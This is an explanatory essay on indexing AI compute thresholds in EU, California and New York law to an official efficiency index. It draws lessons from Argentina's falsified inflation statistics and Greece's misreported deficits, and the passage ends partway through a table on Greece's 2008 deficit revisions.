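# What falsified official statistics teach about an official index of AI efficiency

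## What would an official index of AI efficiency do, and who might want it to be wrong?

A compute threshold is a fixed amount of training computation above which an AI model or its developer comes under extra legal duties. The European Union, California and New York have enacted such thresholds. Because training methods keep improving, developers need less computation each year to reach the same ability, so some people propose lowering the threshold in step with an official index of AI efficiency. That index would be a government statistic with legal consequences, like an inflation rate that sets bond payments or a budget deficit that brings a country under EU supervision. Argentina misreported its inflation rate from 2007 to 2015, and Greece misreported its deficit in the years before 2010.

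### Training compute and algorithmic efficiency

A developer trains a model by running a large body of data through it while computers adjust its parameters, the stored numbers that determine its output. Engineers count the arithmetic in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single step such as multiplying two numbers. The total for all of training is the model's training compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed is a separate measure, given in operations per second. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres, can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, 10,000 of them would need roughly a year to reach 10^26 FLOP.

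Regulators picked training compute because more of it generally makes a model more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Heim and Koessler also list practical merits: developers can estimate compute before training starts, outsiders such as the companies that rent out the chips can check it, and it rises with cost, so a high threshold spares small firms. They still call it a crude proxy for risk and would use it only to decide which models deserve a closer look.

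The weak point of a compute threshold is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much ability a model gains per unit of training compute. Better model designs and training procedures raise it. If efficiency triples in a year, a developer can match last year's 10^26 FLOP model with a third of the compute and stay well under a 10^26 threshold. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites research estimates that efficiency rises threefold to sixtyfold a year, and concludes that a threshold meant to keep dangerous models from being built must be lowered once developers can train them beneath it.

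### The thresholds now in law

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first compute threshold to take effect, with reporting duties starting at 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order when he took office. The thresholds that matter in late 2026 are those of the EU and the two American states.

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of algorithmic improvements. It does this through a delegated act, which is secondary law that the Commission drafts itself under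 a power granted in the main law. Article 51 contains no formula or timetable for these changes.

The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The regulatory threshold has been harder to change. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and EU governments had urged an update and tens of models were about to cross the threshold.

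California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Developers above the threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a full safety framework, while those that meet only the compute test must publish a lighter transparency report, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review.

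Nobody in the California administration can change the 10^26 threshold. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and send recommendations to the Legislature, with the first report due by January 1, 2027. Another California State Assembly analysis describes an earlier draft that would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by rulemaking. Under the enacted clause, the department must consider, among other things, whether a developer can tell before training begins that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify it. A threshold that fell every year would fit the first criterion badly, since a training run that starts under one year's threshold may finish above the next year's.

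New York's RAISE Act copies California's thresholds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a new office in the Department of Financial Services to report each year from 2028, with "recommended updates to this article, if any". The office may also make rules to implement the act, but that kind of power does not ordinarily let an agency replace a number set in the statute, so changing the 10^26 threshold would most likely require new legislation.

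Of these authorities, only the European Commission can clearly change its threshold without new legislation. None of the three update clauses refers to an efficiency index or appoints a body to compile one. The estimates that Barnett cites come from researchers, and no duty under these clauses depends on them.

### The proposal as a formula

An efficiency index would be a published series saying by what factor algorithmic efficiency has risen since a base date. It starts at 1. The rule is a single division:

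**threshold today = original threshold ÷ index**

If efficiency grows by the same factor g every year, the index after t years is g^t. With a threefold gain a year, dividing California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP by the index lowers it to about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year, 1.1 × 10^25 after two (close to the EU's present figure) and 3.7 × 10^24 after three, when the index is 27. This is an index-linked trigger, a rule under which a payment or legal duty starts, stops or changes when an official number reaches a set value. The body that compiles, publishes and revises the number is its custodian.

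The division holds constant the level of ability at which duties begin, but whether legislators should want that is open to dispute. Heim and Koessler see reasons both to lower a threshold over time and to raise it. It might be raised because experience may show that the models it covers pose little risk, and because cheaper computation brings firms with fewer resources to comply under it. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point out that a threshold can cover large models that have turned out harmless while missing small ones that have turned out harmful.

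Forecasts show how a fixed compute threshold could come to cover too many models. In April 2025 about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP and two exceeded 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected that 103 to 306 models would exceed the lower figure by the end of 2028 and 45 to 148 the higher one, simply because developers keep using more compute. Indexing the thresholds to efficiency would add to those totals. Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. It captures a median of 14 to 16 new models a year and needs no efficiency index, but it rises with the leading models and so no longer tracks the level of ability that a legislature may have had in mind. In a finding attached to *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature accepts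 that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risk and leaves the matter to future legislation.

### Who gains from an error

Because the index sits in the denominator, an index that is too low leaves the threshold too high and frees models from duties, while one that is too high brings in more developers. An error in the yearly rate also compounds. Suppose efficiency truly triples each year, and the custodian reports a doubling or a quadrupling instead:

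| Years since base date | Threshold if the index doubles yearly (too low) | Threshold if it triples (correct) | Threshold if it quadruples (too high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^24 |

By the third year, the understated index has left the threshold more than three times too high, so a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP is not covered when it should be. The overstated index has made the threshold too low, and it now covers a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP that should be exempt.

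All but one of the answers below about who would want which error in the index are deductions from what each party would lose, not reports of anything that anyone has done.

Governments that court investment are the exception. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (July 2025) that France and Germany had pushed for a higher EU threshold to ease the burden on local firms. This was ordinary lobbying for a different rule and did not distort a statistic. But if the threshold depended on an index, a government that funded the index's custodian or appointed its head could obtain a higher threshold through a lower index, without having to argue for the change.

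Firms near the threshold also have a direct interest in a low index, because it decides whether they must comply. The largest developers have mixed interests. Their leading models will exceed the threshold on any plausible index, so they will pay for compliance regardless, and an inflated index would impose some of the same costs on smaller rivals. The revenue test in California and New York weakens this motive, because a small firm that crosses the compute threshold owes only the lighter duties. An inflated index would also bring large developers' own smaller models under the rules.

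Regulators have some reason to prefer a high index, because it widens their remit and protects them from blame if a model just below the threshold does serious harm. Arnold and Bernardo count the fear of such overreach among the main obstacles to letting agencies update thresholds. But an understaffed office might prefer a low index, which would leave it fewer companies to supervise.

An overstated index is also more likely to draw complaints than an understated one. It puts duties on particular companies, which have lawyers and a reason to hire an expert to redo the calculation. When the index is understated, the public loses some protection, but nobody in particular is harmed and the exempt firms keep quiet. If that reasoning holds, an understated index is more likely to go uncorrected.

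### Four ways for the number to be wrong

Calling an official figure "false" runs together several different faults, and the evidence that would expose one of them may be useless against another.

Inventing a number is the plainest form of falsification. For example, the custodian might calculate a threefold gain but publish a twofold one. No data support the published figure, and at least one person in the office knows it.

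Choosing a convenient method leaves no such gap. Efficiency has to be measured on some set of tests, and one reasonable set may show it doubling while another shows it quadrupling. A custodian who prefers the doubling because of where it puts the threshold can publish every step of the work, and an auditor who repeats the steps will get the same answer without learning why the custodian chose that set. Outsiders have a better chance of detecting the motive if the custodian had to commit to a method before knowing the result.

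A custodian can also withhold the number, by publishing late or not at all. While efficiency is rising, the last published value is too low, so if the law keeps applying it, the threshold can only be too high. If efficiency triples each year, one missed annual update leaves the threshold three times as high as it should be, a larger error than if the custodian had reported a doubling for that year. If the law has no fallback rule for when the official number is missing, anyone who wants a high threshold doesn't need to falsify anything.

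Honest errors will be common because research estimates of AI efficiency are so far apart. Over many releases, these errors should fall both above and below the true value unless the method is biased, and a custodian acting in good faith corrects them in public. Readers can seldom tell from a single wrong figure whether the error was honest. Firms that an honest revision brings under the law may suspect manipulation, and a manipulated figure can pass for an honest error in a difficult estimate. An honest error also becomes withholding if the custodian finds it and leaves it uncorrected, even though the published series has not changed.

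## How did Argentina falsify its inflation rate, and how was it found out?

Argentina's government falsified its inflation rate by choosing methods that suited it and withholding data, and from January 2007 it published rates that did not match prices in the shops. Statisticians calculate inflation from the consumer price index (CPI), the official measure of the price of a fixed basket of goods and services. INDEC, the national statistics institute, was responsible for Argentina's CPI and had once been one of the best such institutes in Latin America, according to The Economist's *Don’t lie to me, Argentina* (2012).

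### From shop prices to an inflation rate

To build a CPI, statisticians choose a basket of goods and services and weight each item by its share of household spending. Every month, collectors record the prices of the same items at a sample of shops. If a shop stops selling an item, they replace it under a fixed rule. The office then averages the price changes within each category, such as bread or rent, and adds up the categories by weight. It usually publishes the categories as well as the total, so outsiders can check the sum. INDEC's main index covered only greater Buenos Aires.

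Argentina's inflation reached 12.3% in 2005. In 2006 the government imposed price controls, organised boycotts of some retailers and began pressing INDEC's staff for changes that would lower the reported rate. *Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics* (Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, 2016) describes the changes the government requested.

The government wanted to know which shops INDEC sampled. Confidentiality rules protect such data because an official who has the list can pressure only those shops to hold prices down, and the index will then record true prices from shops that no longer resemble the rest. The government also asked for automatic substitutions that would cut the weight of items with high inflation. Some substitution is proper, since shoppers do switch when beef gets expensive, but a rule that only removes the items whose prices rise fastest will lower the index whatever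 shoppers do. It also wanted INDEC to enter prices from the price-control lists even when the sampled shop did not stock the goods. This request came closest to making up prices, because nobody could buy the goods there at the recorded price.

Guillermo Moreno, the secretary of domestic trade, led the campaign. In October 2006 he hired a market-research firm to produce an alternative CPI. Graciela Bevacqua, the statistician in charge of the CPI, recalled that Moreno also tried to get her to drop decimals instead of rounding them. According to The Economist's *The price of cooking the books* (2012), this could reduce a monthly rate of 1.9%, which compounds to 25.3% a year, to 1%, which compounds to 12.7%.

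### The takeover in January 2007

INDEC's staff kept a running weekly estimate of each month's inflation, and the January 2007 readings are some of the most telling evidence in the case. Two prosecutors, Luciani and Ipohorski Lenkiewicz (2024), set them out in their closing argument against Moreno, *Alegato Causa N° 5197/2007 Manipulación de datos en el INDEC*. The estimate was 1.5% in the first week and 2.1% in the second and third. After Moreno's assistant, Beatriz Paglieri, arrived at INDEC, the third week's reading fell from 2.1% to 1.5%. In the fourth week, after Bevacqua and another senior statistician, Clyde Charré de Trabucchi, were removed, the estimate was 1.1%, which INDEC published as the official rate for January. The prosecutors give February's rate as 0.3%, while Cavallo and colleagues give it as 0.4%.

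The prosecutors' outline also shows how they believed Paglieri's team falsified the index. It contrasts a "pure" January index with Paglieri's, refers to data brought in from outside the normal process, and lists patches and caps in INDEC's software. The caps presumably limited price rises to a set maximum. Later that year INDEC altered the inflation rate of Mendoza province before using it in the national index.

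President Néstor Kirchner signed the decree that put Paglieri in Bevacqua's job. INDEC's director resigned in March, and in July the government fired Cynthia Pok, who ran the national household survey. The prosecutors name several others the government displaced, including Bevacqua's deputy, the CPI's coordinator, a price analyst and a member of the computing office. These people would have noticed if the figures changed between the price collectors' forms and the published total.

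INDEC then made the index harder for outsiders to check. It stopped publishing several detailed series and announced "methodological changes" without ever disclosing what they were. In May 2008 it changed the CPI's weights and dropped a national index that had used prices from seven provinces.

In August 2024, a court sentenced Moreno to three years in prison and banned him from public office for six years (MercoPress, *Former CFK Trade Secretary handed down 3-yr sentence*, 2024). It also convicted Paglieri and acquitted two of her collaborators. The convictions survived a first appeal (La Voz, *La Justicia confirmó la condena contra Guillermo Moreno por manipular datos*). But in July 2026, appeal judges held that the case had lapsed (Cappiello, *Un fallo judicial benefició a Guillermo Moreno*, 2026). In September, they sent it back to the trial court, which must now decide, almost twenty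 years after the manipulation, whether too much time has passed for Moreno's conviction to stand (Cappiello, *Mandan a un tribunal oral a revisar si corresponde anular la condena*, 2026).

### Motives and costs

Argentines had lived through hyperinflation in the late 1980s, and a presidential election was due in October 2007. Bevacqua thought the election was the main motive. But she also told the magazine GlobalMarkets, for its 2011 report *ARGENTINA*, that one official had justified the intervention as a way to pay less to foreign holders of inflation-linked bonds.

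The coupon payments and principal of an inflation-linked bond both grow in proportion to the CPI. Argentina owed about $50 billion on these bonds when the manipulation began, according to the economist Stefan Nagel in a comment printed with the study by Cavallo and colleagues. Nagel calculated that understating inflation by ten percentage points would save the government about $5 billion a year in principal alone. Miguel Kiguel, a former Argentine finance secretary, estimated in 2011 that the manipulation had reduced the country's debt by $22 billion and its interest payments by $800 million.

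Cavallo (2013), in *Online and Official Price Indexes*, doubts that money was the main reason. He reports two financial explanations given at the time, the bonds and a budget rule that let the federal government withhold tax revenue from the provinces if it forecast low inflation, but he considers both gains negligible compared with the damage. He thinks the government probably meant to hide a rise in inflation that it believed was temporary, then found the lie harder to admit every year. Bevacqua similarly said the affair "just got out of their hands". If they are right, a custodian may start falsifying an index without planning to continue for eight years.

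Investors reacted quickly. The "real" yield that data services quote for an inflation-linked bond assumes that the official inflation rate is true. If it is not, Nagel shows, the quoted figure becomes:

**true real yield + true inflation − reported inflation**

The yield on Argentina's inflation-linked bonds rose from about 5% in 2007 to nearly 15% in 2008, an increase roughly the size of the understatement. Buyers had stopped paying for inflation protection that they no longer expected to get. New borrowing also became more expensive, and in 2008 the government paid Venezuela 15% on newly issued debt. Bank deposits fell and money left the country, until the government imposed exchange controls in 2011. The false CPI cannot explain all of this, because the world financial crisis and a long conflict with farmers occurred in the same period.

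In late 2008 the government nationalised the private pension plans, which left the state's own pension funds holding most of the inflation-linked debt. From then on, much of what the treasury saved by understating inflation came out of Argentines' retirement savings.

### The shadow indices

INDEC's employees told the public about the interference within weeks, and from February 2007 they demonstrated every month. Opposition senators asked a federal prosecutor, Manuel Garrido, to step in, and by May he had spoken of serious irregularities. These witnesses could show that officials had tampered with the index, but they could not supply the true inflation rate for the months that followed. That required a shadow index, an independent measure of inflation, and Argentina soon had several.

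| Shadow index | How its makers built it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| PriceStats, first public in March 2008 | Software copied prices from the websites of large retailers | Large retailers only; few services |
| Provincial index | Weighted average of nine provinces' own CPIs, with the weights that best matched INDEC's index before 2007 | Provinces relied on federal money |
| Buenos Aires City, led by Bevacqua, from 2008 | Sampled prices in the capital and applied INDEC's old method | Used other sources' data for 2007 |
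| Congress average, from May 2011 | Opposition legislators averaged private economists' estimates | Contained no prices of its own |

Cavallo and colleagues plotted all four shadow indices against the official rate. The four stayed close together and on average ran about ten percentage points a year above INDEC's figure. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because Bevacqua's series used Mendoza's index and a private firm's data for 2007, and the Congress figure was only an average of private estimates. Not every province reported high inflation, either. In the discussion of the paper, the economist Marshall Reinsdorf mentioned a sample of five provinces in which one reported 40%, two 30% and two only 10%. Still, the online and provincial indices came from different institutions with different data, and both showed inflation far above the official rate.

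The online index received the most thorough testing. From October 2007 to March 2011 Cavallo's software visited the website of Argentina's largest supermarket every day and recorded the price of everything on sale, including 781 varieties of milk. For each category he took the geometric mean of the day's price changes:

**R = [(p₁ today ÷ p₁ yesterday) × … × (pₙ today ÷ pₙ yesterday)]^(1/n)**

Here p₁ to pₙ are the prices of the category's n products. Multiplying the daily values of R gives an index for the category, and Cavallo averaged these indexes using the official CPI weights. He compared the result with the same categories of the official index.

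People trusted the online index largely because the method had worked elsewhere. Cavallo applied it to one supermarket in each of four other countries. Average annual inflation in Chile was 3.00% online and 3.19% officially, and in Venezuela it was 27.43% and 29.38%. The averages for Brazil and Colombia were also close, though in Brazil and Venezuela the online and official rates rose and fell at different times. In Argentina the online rate averaged 20.14% a year and the official rate 8.38%.

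Cavallo then checked whether the gap had an innocent explanation. To test whether the supermarket was unusual, he looked at a second, online-only retailer with richer customers, and it also showed inflation well above the official rate. INDEC's defenders could attribute the gap to price controls, so he built an index from the 597 products that had been under control at some point. Its average inflation was about the same as that of the other online indices, because retailers raised prices faster once each control ended. He also copied the basket of basic foods that INDEC used to measure extreme poverty. By March 2011 its cost had risen 91% according to online prices and 31% according to official figures.

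Cavallo's online data covered food, drink and household goods, which make up just under half of the weight in Argentina's CPI, and came from shops in one city. Rents and most services were missing. Cavallo also had a stake in the method, as a founder of the academic project connected to the firm PriceStats. The broader provincial CPIs and Bevacqua's index are useful checks on his results because they included much of what the online data lacked and showed similar rates.

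The government also influenced the online index through price controls. In February 2013 it extended them to hundreds of products at the large chains, where PriceStats collected most of its data. The PriceStats annual rate fell from 25.8% in January to 17.7% in May, while households still expected inflation of nearly 30%. Part of the fall was real, since shoppers did pay the controlled prices. But the controls affected an index based on the large chains more than they affected prices in general. Secrecy about INDEC's sample had been meant to prevent this kind of distortion.

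### How far the official number drifted

According to The Economist, PriceStats measured a 137% rise in prices from the start of 2007 to February 2012, while INDEC reported 44%. Those rises multiply the price level by 2.37 and 1.44, so the official level was too low by a factor of about 1.65 (2.37 ÷ 1.44). The gap kept growing. El Cronista's *Intervención del Indec y manipulación del IPC, los mayores fracasos de Moreno* gives totals for roughly seven years from December 2006.

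| Period | Official rise | Independent rise | Official level too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2007 to March 2011, supermarket goods | 35% | just over 100% (online) | 1.5 |
| Start of 2007 to early 2012 | 44% | 137% (PriceStats) | 1.65 |
| About seven years from December 2006 | 83% | 283% (provinces) | 2.1 |
| About seven years from December 2006 | 83% | 314% (Bevacqua) | 2.3 |

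If an AI efficiency index reported that efficiency doubled each year when it actually tripled, the index would be about as far off after two years as Argentina's CPI was after seven.

INDEC's own publications also gave readers reason to doubt its inflation rate. In 2009 President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner appointed five public universities to study the institute. Their report was ready in July 2010, but the government did not publish it, and only the University of Buenos Aires put its findings online. According to GlobalMarkets' summary, INDEC's wage index had risen 80% between March 2007 and April 2010 and its CPI only 28%, which would mean that real wages had grown by about 40% in three years. The university also compared INDEC's CPI with those of three provinces. The relationship between them explained 67% of the variation before 2007 and 35% afterwards.

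An office that falsifies one number has to keep it consistent with all the others, and INDEC failed to do this in its statistics for the whole economy too. To calculate real growth, it divided the value of output by a broader price index, the GDP deflator. In late 2012 it let the deflator show inflation of about 20% while the CPI showed 10%. If INDEC had used the CPI's figure, the economy would have appeared to grow by more than 15% a year, which nobody would have believed. Payments on some bonds also depended on growth.

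Much later, *Tampering with inflation data* (Miranda Zanetti, Delbianco and Tohmé, 2019) applied a purely statistical test based on Benford's law. Under this law, the leading digit in many sets of numbers is 1 about 30% of the time and 9 less than 5% of the time. Argentina's official inflation series for 2006 to 2015 did not fit this pattern, but an independent series for the same years, Argentina's earlier records and other countries' series all did. Simulations ruled out rounding and changes of base year as the cause. The test suggests tampering but does not show its direction or size, and it needs many observations. An index published once a year would take decades to produce enough.

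This evidence doesn't show exactly how INDEC arrived at its figures after 2007. Cavallo found that one third of the online inflation rate closely matched the official rate as it rose and fell. He suspected that somebody simply changed the total at the end, where only a handful of people would see it. If he was right, a price jump should still have appeared in the official figures at a third of its size. But when farmers blocked the roads in March 2008, the online price of the basic food basket jumped and the official price barely moved. Software caps would explain this better, and so would removing items whose prices spiked. Ana María Edwin, then head of INDEC, openly defended removing such items, arguing that poor people stop buying tomatoes when they get expensive. INDEC may well have used different methods at different times.

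Edwin also countered that INDEC had overstated inflation under Bevacqua, perhaps to benefit bondholders. Her evidence was that the old index had ignored the prices Moreno had agreed with the retailers. Cavallo's index of controlled products is a fair answer, since even those products' prices rose much faster than the official figures.

### Fines for publishing a different number

In February 2011 Moreno wrote to more than half a dozen consultancies and gave them 48 hours to justify their inflation estimates. He relied on a truth-in-advertising law and accused them of misleading consumers. INDEC itself reviewed the answers. Firms that did not reply risked a fine, but Bevacqua and another economist replied and were still fined about 500,000 pesos each, according to GlobalMarkets. In March the consultancy Economía & Regiones stopped publishing its figures, citing "unjust persecution". In September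 the government threatened private economists with criminal prosecution if they kept publishing their estimates.

The courts sided with the economists. El Cronista's *Revés judicial para el Gobierno* reported that federal appeal judges had annulled the fines on Bevacqua and several consultancies. Another judge, Claudio Bonadio, charged Moreno with abuse of authority for fining twelve firms to silence them, according to Notife's *Procesan a Moreno por sus abusos en defensa de la inflación oficial*. But litigation is slow, and a small consultancy can give in long before it wins. Cavallo wrote that most independent economists had been forced to comply and that seven provinces had announced they would stop publishing their own estimates.

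The unofficial inflation estimates that lasted were those whose publishers the government could not punish. Members of Congress were immune from prosecution, so opposition legislators collected the private estimates and published the average under their own names. PriceStats was an American company that gathered its prices remotely, which is why The Economist chose it to replace INDEC's figures in its tables in February 2012. The magazine feared that the government would put pressure on a provincial statistics office. It also turned down an Argentine analyst who offered data on condition that it conceal the source and slightly disguise the numbers.

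### What the public did with a false number

By late 2012 Argentines had lived with two inflation rates for almost six years. Cavallo and colleagues used the situation to test how people treat a statistic that they know to be biased. They considered three possibilities: people might believe the official figure, ignore it, or correct it. For the last they wrote down a model in which a person's new estimate of inflation is a weighted average of three things:

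**new estimate = a × prior belief + b × unofficial figure + c × (official figure − believed bias)**

The weights a, b and c add up to 1. If a person believes the official rate is ten points too low, an official 10% should affect them roughly as an unofficial 20% would.

In December 2012 the researchers added an experiment to an online opinion poll of Argentine adults, with 3,138 usable responses. A control group of 750 received no information. Each of the others read one sentence that put the past year's inflation at about 10, 20 or 30% and attributed the figure either to an official INDEC indicator or to an unofficial source. The official figures were the CPI (about 10%), the GDP deflator (about 20%) and wage growth (about 30%), and the researchers chose three existing unofficial estimates to match. Respondents then estimated inflation over the past year themselves. The control group's average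 estimate was 28.3%.

| Rate in the message | Average belief after an official source | Average belief after an unofficial source |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.6% | 26.4% |
| 20% | 33.6% | 28.9% |
| 30% | 42.1% | 34.8% |

Respondents did not ignore official figures, since a higher one produced higher beliefs about inflation. They did not take them at face value either, since an official 30% moved their beliefs much further than an unofficial 30%. As the model predicted, respondents who read of an official 10% gave almost the same average as those who read of an unofficial 20%, and an official 20% came close to an unofficial 30%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The actual official CPI rate of 10% hardly shifted beliefs from the control group's average, perhaps because respondents had already allowed for it.

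The result is limited evidence that the public saw through the official figures. Some 61% of the sample had completed higher education, against 16% of the population, and only 24% had voted for Fernández de Kirchner, against 54%, though reweighting the sample to match the population gave similar results. Nagel objected that respondents must have taken every official figure for the CPI, though only one of the three was. Ricardo Reis, another economist who commented on the paper, pointed out that people's answers shift towards a number in the question even when it is useless, and that the data cannot show whether people added ten points to the official rate or, say, doubled it. Cavallo and colleagues accept part of this, having found in earlier work that only about half of such reactions are genuine. However, the household surveys support the result without prompting respondents with a number.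 After 2007, people's expectations moved away from the official rate and followed the unofficial ones.

Argentines could discount the error because they knew about it, and they had unusual help in correcting for it. Newspapers discussed inflation constantly, the bias stayed close to ten points, and rival estimates were easy to find. Nagel contrasts this with Ecuador, where a software bug distorted the official inflation rate for several months and substantially shifted people's expectations.

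### A rule takes the published figure as it stands

Argentine unions, including public-sector ones, used the independent inflation figures to negotiate pay. In February 2011 the education ministry agreed to raise teachers' pay by 30%, when official inflation was 10%. Bondholders could not do the same, because their contracts tied payment to the official index. They could sell their bonds at a price that allowed for the bias, but they could not make the government pay based on PriceStats figures.

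A compute threshold that depends on an index would put a regulator in the bondholders' position. Suppose true efficiency has risen by a factor of 2.37 but the index's custodian publishes 1.44, the two figures for Argentina's price level in 2012. A threshold that began at 10^26 FLOP should now be 4.2 × 10^25, but the legal threshold would be 6.9 × 10^25. A developer that trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would have no obligations under it, even if the regulator, the press and the developer all know the index is wrong.

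Legislators could write the public's correction into the rule, for instance by adding a fixed amount to each year's reported gain. That would work only while the bias stayed the same, and a custodian who knew of the clause could lower the figure a little further to cancel it. Legislators could instead give somebody the power to declare the official number wrong and replace it. In Argentina, the government that published the false number was not going to use such a power against itself. When a holder of inflation-linked bonds went to court, a federal appeals court endorsed INDEC's measurements, according to El Cronista's *Tras fallo judicial a su favor, Moreno desafía a quienes descreían*.

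## How did Greece misreport its deficit while the European Union was checking it?

Greece, like every EU country, had to send its deficit figures twice a year to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Eurostat questioned the figures, sent staff to Athens to discuss them, and several times published a reservation, a notice that it doubted the numbers. Greek officials still misreported the deficit for 1997 to 2003, and did so again in the years before the debt crisis of 2010.

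### From unpaid bills to a deficit ratio

A government runs a deficit when it spends more than it takes in. To compare countries of different sizes, the EU divides the deficit by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces in a year:

**deficit ratio = (government spending − government revenue) ÷ GDP**

The EU's ceiling is 3% of GDP for government deficits and 60% for government debt. Countries had to pass a deficit test before adopting the euro. Afterwards, a persistent breach could bring a fine of up to 0.5% of GDP, according to *Revealed*, Dunbar's 2003 article in the finance magazine Risk.

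Under the EU's accounting rules, most spending counts in the year the government incurs it. If a public hospital receives medicines in 2008 and pays for them in 2010, the cost belongs in the 2008 deficit. The figure is right only if somebody tells the statisticians about the unpaid bill.

The European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010) describes how Greece's deficit data reached Eurostat. Greece's 134 public hospitals, 126 social security funds and 1,033 municipalities filled in survey forms for the National Statistical Service. The General Accounting Office, part of the finance ministry, compiled the central government's accounts, and another unit of the ministry supplied the figures on EU grants. The statistical service combined these data into tables and sent them to Eurostat. The finance ministry, which had to keep the deficit below 3%, therefore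 supplied much of the data and also had authority over the statistical service that reported it.

### The 2004 review

Eurostat had publicly doubted Greece's figures since 2002. In spring 2004 a new government ordered an audit of the public finances, and that September Greece raised its reported deficits for 2000 to 2003. Eurostat then went back to 1997 with Greek officials. Eurostat (2004) gives the results as a percentage of GDP:

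| Year | Deficit before the review | Deficit after the review |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| 1998 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| 1999 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 2000 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| 2001 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| 2002 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| 2003 | 1.7 | 4.6 |

The largest correction to Greece's deficit figures for 2000 to 2002 was for military equipment. Under the rules, a government that buys a warship records the cost when the ship arrives and treats earlier payments as advances, which do not add to the deficit. In 2002 Greek officials told Eurostat that they had full information on deliveries. In 2004 they admitted that the statistical service had received no such information since 1997. Because payments were recorded as advances and deliveries were not recorded at all, most of the equipment bought with borrowed money never counted as spending.

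Greece left some interest out of its reported spending in a similar way. From 1995 the government agreed with major banks, most of which it owned, to postpone the interest on some of its bonds and add it to the debt. Greek officials promised Eurostat in 1997, and again in 1998, to count this interest as spending, but in September 2004 they admitted that they had been under-recording it all along.

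The figure for 1999 mattered most, because Greece qualified for the euro on it. *The Greek data crises* (Andersen, 2020) reports that an official assessment in May 2000 put that year's deficit at 1.6% of GDP. Eurostat later revised it to 3.4%, above the 3% ceiling. The revised deficit would have been 2.6% without the correction for military equipment, or 2.7% without the one for capital injections, so leaving out either correction would have kept Greece under the ceiling. Capital injections are payments into state-owned companies. Many of them were closer to subsidies, but Greece had recorded them as purchases of shares, which leave the deficit unchanged because the government gets an asset for its money.

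Both corrections left some room for argument. Eurostat had to record the military spending by payment date because no delivery dates were available, and the two methods can give different amounts in any single year. The EU had also changed its accounting rules in 2000, although Eurostat judged that this made little difference to the figures for earlier years. Later revisions settled the matter, and Andersen reports that the 1999 deficit eventually rose to 5.8%.

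In November 2004 Greece's finance minister, Giorgios Alogoskoufis, admitted that the deficit had not been below 3% in any year since 1999. Commission officials said Greece's euro membership was not in question, according to DW's *Greece Admits Breaking Rules* (2004).

### The 2009 figures

In spring 2009 Greece forecast a deficit of 3.7% of GDP for that year. On 21 October, shortly after another change of government, it raised the forecast to 12.5%, according to the European Commission. In April 2010 the estimate rose to 13.6%, and Eurostat warned that it might rise by another 0.3 to 0.5 points. On 15 November 2010 the estimate reached 15.4%. Agence Europe's *First "reliable" Greek statistics in five years* (2010) quotes a Commission spokesperson who called these the first Greek figures in five or six years without a "yes, but".

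The jump from 3.7% to 12.5% is a poor measure of falsification, although people often cite it as one. Both numbers were forecasts, which no Commission service checked. The Commission attributed the change partly to the economic crisis and to overspending in an election year, and only partly to accounting decisions. The revisions to the 2008 deficit are better evidence, because that year was already over. Eurostat accepted 5.0% in April 2009, and Greece then reported 5.6% on 2 October and 7.7% on 21 October.

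In late October the statistical service also used the new forecast to raise its estimate of the deficit for the second quarter of 2009 from €3.5 billion to €12.4 billion. Its staff spread the ministry's full-year forecast over the quarters, although EU rules require quarterly figures to be based on direct sources as far as possible. They had not discovered €9 billion of new bills.

### What went into the 2008 revision

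Between April and 21 October 2009, Greece added €6.3 billion to its reported 2008 deficit. The Commission examined the additions one by one in its January 2010 report.

| Item | Added to the 2008 deficit (€ million) | Commission's view |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital debts | 2,600 | Deliberate misreporting up to and including 2 October; wrong method on 21 October |
| Transfer to an electricity company's social security fund | 710 | Doubtful, since two Greek offices contradicted each other |
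| Taxes | 650 | Probably an error of estimation |
| Social security funds and municipalities | 600 | Greek explanation insufficient |
| Interest | 450 | Deliberate misreporting |
| Closed extra-budgetary accounts | 300 | Deliberate misreporting |
| Loan to DEKA, a privatisation agency | 230 | Probably an error |
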